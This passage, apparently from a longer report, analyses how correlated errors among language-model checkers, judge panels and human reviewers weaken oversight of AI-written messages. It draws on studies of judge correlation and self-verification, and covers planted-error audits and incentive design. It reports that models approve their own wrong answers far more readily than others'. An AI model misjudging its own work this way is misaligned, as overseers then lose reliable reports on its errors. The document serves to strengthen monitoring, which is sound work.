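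- Two checkers both miss 0.9 × 0.16% + 0.1 × 40.96% = 4.2% of errors.

The checkers here are independent on any given error. But if the first misses an error, that error is probably a hard one, so the second is more likely to miss it too.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an example with a much larger effect. A single program fails on 0.58% of inputs, and two programs fail together on 0.37%. If the failures were independent, the two would fail together on only 0.0034% of inputs, a rate about 110 times lower. Littlewood et al. add that engineers can seldom use the model to predict the reliability of a particular system, because measuring how hard each input is would take many separately written programs.

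Under the same model, using two checkers that work in different ways can reduce the number of errors both miss. Each checker then has its own θ, and the covariance of the two replaces the variance. This covariance can be zero or even negative. In the example, suppose the second checker finds a different tenth of the errors hard, and misses 4% of those that are hard for the first. Both checkers then miss only 0.64% of errors, less than the 1% obtained by multiplying their miss rates. At the same overall miss rate, a second checker is therefore more useful if it tends to miss different errors from the first.

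### Nine judges and about two votes

Kohli tested nine language models from seven companies on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The models labelled 1,000 sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct label for each pair.

Kohli calculated the effective number of votes by dividing the number of judges, k, by the same design effect as for grouped messages, with φ in place of ρ:

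k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

However many similar judges join the panel, the effective number can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other inference datasets, the panel was 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points less accurate than its best member. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% accuracy on MNLI.

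All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them. If their errors were independent, they would have been right on more than 99.9%. Unanimous approval from nine models is therefore much weaker evidence for letting a message through than it seems.

Choosing models from different companies helped little. The average correlation (φ) was 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average φ from 0.39 to 0.46. Disagreement among the human annotators, which Kohli used to measure how hard an item is, explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. The models seem to share difficulties that people don't have, which is a reason to include people among the checks.

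As with grouped messages, the effective number describes only a variance, so auditors shouldn't use it as an exponent. If each judge misses 10% of errors, using it that way would put the share missed by all nine at 0.1^2.18, or 0.7%. That is close to the 6 in 1,000 in the graded column of the table above, but the blind-spot column has the same effective number and 42 joint misses in 1,000.

There are also several reasons why Kohli's φ may not apply to grounding checks:

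- Inference resembles grounding, with the file as the first sentence and the claim as the second. But the datasets contain short pairs, and a grounding checker may have to search a long file.
- The judges were wrong on about a third of the MNLI pairs, many of which divide human readers too. On pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the effective number was 2.67, slightly higher but still far from nine.
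- When all nine judges were wrong, about half the mistakes were wrongly choosing "contradiction". If the correct label was "neither", this wouldn't matter to a grounding check, because a claim that the file contradicts and one that it doesn't mention are both ungrounded.
- Kohli's φ covers every kind of mistake. The service needs the correlation of misses among real errors, which could be higher or lower.

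Kohli also found an effective number of 1.99 when the models chose the better of two answers, so strong correlation isn't limited to inference. The service should expect strong correlation but measure its own effective number.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared answers to multiple-choice questions from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the second, which had more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

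These percentages suggest that the models share misconceptions, but they don't show how often two models are wrong on the same question, because they cover only questions that both got wrong. When Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own, the results overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because the judge passed wrong answers that matched its own.

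The legal benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) shows how shared errors affect voting. It gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to identify which one. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

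Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's poor performance to correlated errors. These probably contributed, but the panel also included models with accuracies as low as 57.7%, and weak models can outvote strong ones even when their errors are uncorrelated. A panel of the four best models would have been a better test.

Two of the hardest questions depended on a government resolution that the prompt did not include, so no amount of voting could have supplied the answer. The service would have the same problem if it gave ten checkers an extract that was missing the relevant page.

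### Models that check their own work

The simplest second check is to ask the model that wrote a message whether the message is right. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six open-weight models that answer questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

The judges might simply have been lenient, so Jin and colleagues had every model judge wrong answers from all six models without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of a judge accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it had written the answer itself. A judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own.

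Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't fix this, because in 79.0% of cases the model repeated the error or gave a compatible answer. Narrower questions worked better. The model had to name a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival, look for that detail without seeing either answer, and use what it found to choose between them.

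In a first test, this approach withdrew approval from 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers, but also from 12.1% of the rightly accepted ones. If the service withdrew approval from 12.1% of sound messages, it would add more than 100,000 false alarms a month. The models were fairly small and did worse on medical images than on general ones, so a text checker may do better. Assuming that a model can audit its own output would still be risky.

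A single checker can also repeat its mistake on several outputs. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) studied a training method in which a model writes eight answers to the same mathematics problem and a program marks each one. The correlation of marking errors within a group was 0.53, so eight verdicts gave as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Answers with fractions, square roots or symbols had strongly correlated errors, while those with units had almost no correlated errors.

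Xin cautions that the correlation may partly reflect the difficulty of the problems and does not try to separate the two causes. The main result comes from one small model, and the 0.66 for a larger one is preliminary. For the service, the limited lesson is that asking the model for a new draft won't help if the checker misreads a certain form of date and the new draft uses the same form.

### When repeated or varied checks help

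Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026) are much more hopeful in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They prove that if judges are right more often than not and make independent mistakes, the error rate of a majority vote falls exponentially with the number of judges. If each judge wrongly approves 25% of bad answers, a majority vote of 17 judges approves 1.2%. Their experiments matched the theory, but they simulated the judges by randomly flipping correct labels with 25% probability. This made the errors independent by construction, so the experiments confirm the arithmetic but don't test whether real judges make independent mistakes.

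Starting a fresh conversation for each call, as they recommend, stops one call from influencing the next but doesn't make a hard message easier to check. In the earlier example, a checker missed 4% of easy errors and 64% of hard ones. If its misses vary at random from run to run, a majority vote of 17 runs catches practically all the easy errors but misses 88% of the hard ones, because each run is more likely than not to miss a hard error. Total misses fall only from 100 to 88 per 1,000 errors.

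The managers could instead hold every message that any of the 17 runs flags. This would catch nearly all the hard errors, since the chance that all 17 runs miss one is 0.64^17, or about 0.05%. But if false alarms also varied independently, the managers would hold 29% of sound messages. If the checker gives the same verdict every time, neither rule improves on a single run.

Kohli also discusses a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues, in which panels of smaller, diverse models did better than single large judges on six datasets. Kohli explains that a panel can easily beat the average judge while still doing worse than the best one. This makes a panel a reasonable choice for an organisation that doesn't know which judge is best for its messages. But anyone with enough human labels to find the best judge should compare it with the panel before paying for both.

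### Planting known errors

To learn how often two checks miss the same errors, auditors need errors whose locations they already know. They can insert an ungrounded claim into each of, say, 1,000 sound messages, then run both checks on those messages without warning the reviewers.

| | Second check catches it | Second check misses it |
|---|---|---|
| First check catches it | 845 | 55 |
| First check misses it | 55 | 45 |

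Each check misses 100 errors, so if the misses were independent, both checks would be expected to miss the same error 10 times. They did so 45 times, which gives a φ of (0.045 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.39. The exact 95% interval for the joint miss rate is about 3.3% to 6.0%.

If the auditors plant only easy errors, each checker in the earlier example would miss 4% of them and both would miss the same 0.16%, so the pair's miss rate would appear 26 times lower than it is. The auditors should therefore copy the forms of real errors from past audits and complaints, including plausible dates, claims that something is missing, and mistakes that arise when the model receives only part of a file. The test will still leave out kinds of error that nobody has found. The auditors also have to keep the altered messages out of the delivery system.

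Demonstrating a very low joint miss rate takes many planted errors. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of errors get past both checks, the auditors would need to plant 2,995 errors and have at least one check catch each of them. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli make the same objection to multiplying the failure rates of software versions. They argue that no feasible experiment can establish that the versions fail independently at the extreme reliability life-critical systems require.

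### Estimating the missed errors from the overlap

Capture-recapture estimates the number of missed errors from real messages. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch carries the mark. If the first check finds n₁ real errors, the second finds n₂, and m are on both lists, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the month contains 1,000 major errors and each check finds 900. If the checks are independent, 810 errors are on both lists, and the formula gives the correct total, 900 × 900 / 810 = 1,000.

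With a φ of 0.39, 845 errors are on both lists. The checks have found 955 different errors, and the formula gives 900 × 900 / 845 = 959. An auditor would conclude that about 4 errors remain, but 45 do. The formula undercounts because a large overlap lowers its estimate of how many errors remain, and here the overlap is large because both checks find the same easy errors.

The auditor can't detect this dependence from the lists alone, because estimating φ requires the number of errors that both checks missed, which is unknown. If the dependence is positive, the estimated total is best treated as a rough lower limit. The estimate is more trustworthy when the second list comes from a different kind of source, such as recipients' complaints. Even then, the lists may be dependent, because an obvious error may be both easier to detect and more likely to draw a complaint.

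A random sample of unflagged messages doesn't need any assumption about dependence between the checks, but with 45 errors among about 960,000 messages, a sample of 20,000 would contain only about one on average. Planted errors give a much more precise estimate for the kinds of error the auditors have thought of, while the random sample can occasionally reveal other kinds.

### Reviewers who see the verdict first

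Human reviewers can end up repeating the automated check's result, an effect called anchoring. If the screen shows "no problem found" above a message, a reviewer may read the message less carefully than one who sees only the message and the file.

Managers can measure how showing the checker's verdict affects reviewers by planting errors that the checker has missed. Suppose they plant 200 and show the verdict with a random half. Reviewers miss 30 of the 100 errors without a verdict and 60 of the 100 with one. The difference is about four and a half standard errors, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Showing the verdict makes reviewers miss 30 more of every 100 errors that the checker misses.

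Anchoring can also inflate the error count. The service's first checker flags 900 real errors and about 20,000 sound messages. If reviewers who see the flag confirm 5% of the false alarms, they add about 1,000 nonexistent errors and more than double the count of confirmed errors. The managers can avoid this by hiding the flags and mixing unflagged messages into the same queue.

Reviewers should record their own label before they see any other verdict. If the software later shows them the checker's reasons and lets them change their label, it should keep both labels, because only the first is independent evidence. Blind review removes the influence of the verdict, but the reviewer and the model may still both miss a well-hidden error.

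### Auditors paid by those they audit

Checkers can also share an interest in finding nothing. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to have their pollution audited, and they chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a randomised trial of a different arrangement.

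The two-year trial covered 473 plants. In the treatment group, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Auditors in the treatment group were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution.

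The trial is strong evidence that the package worked, because random assignment rules out the possibility that cleaner plants had chosen stricter auditors. It doesn't show how much each part contributed. An organisation that copied only the random assignment, without the fixed fee and repeated measurements, might see a smaller effect.

A second auditor under the old arrangement would have helped little, since both would have wanted the plant's business. The service faces a similar risk if the company that supplies its model also supplies the checker, or if the managers hire the auditors and can replace them after a bad report. The Gujarat results also suggest that it is a warning sign when many audits report error rates just under the limit and very few report rates just over it. Someone should then repeat a random selection of the audits.

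### Removing the shared cause

The managers can compare possible remedies by asking which cause of joint misses each one removes.

| Remedy | Shared cause that it removes | Errors that can still get past |
|---|---|---|
| Second model with the same inputs | Habits of one model | Errors that both models find hard, and facts missing from the inputs |
| Different evidence | The same incomplete extract | Mistakes in the second source |
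| Automatic lookup of cited sources | Persuasive wording | Claims with no exact value to compare, or with the wrong source |
| Blind human review | The first verdict, and difficulties that only models have | Errors that people find hard too |
| Separately chosen auditors | An interest in a good result | Errors that honest auditors overlook |

Checking against different evidence from what the model used matters most for claims that something is missing. If the model wrote "we have no record of your form" because its extract of the file left out the form, a checker with the same extract will approve the sentence. A checker that searches the whole file, or the post room's separate list of scanned letters, can catch the error.

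The managers can extend the software check of dates against the case database by having the software look up every record that a message cites and confirm that each cited document exists. The software can't judge whether a paragraph supports a conclusion, so language models and people still have to check such claims. The managers can narrow the model's task by hiding the message, asking the model "What payment date does the file give?", and having software compare the answer with the message. This borrows the idea behind Jin and colleagues' narrower questions.

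Unlike the other remedies, using separately chosen auditors addresses the incentive to overlook errors. Auditors have less reason to do so if a panel that represents recipients selects them, pays them a fixed fee and has others repeat some of their work. They could still miss the same errors as the service if they use the same checker on the same extracts.

The planted errors that both existing checks missed can be used to test any new check directly. Suppose a model from another company catches 8 of those 45 errors and a lookup catches 25. The lookup is the better addition, even if the model catches more of all 1,000 planted errors, because the existing checks already catch most of the 1,000.
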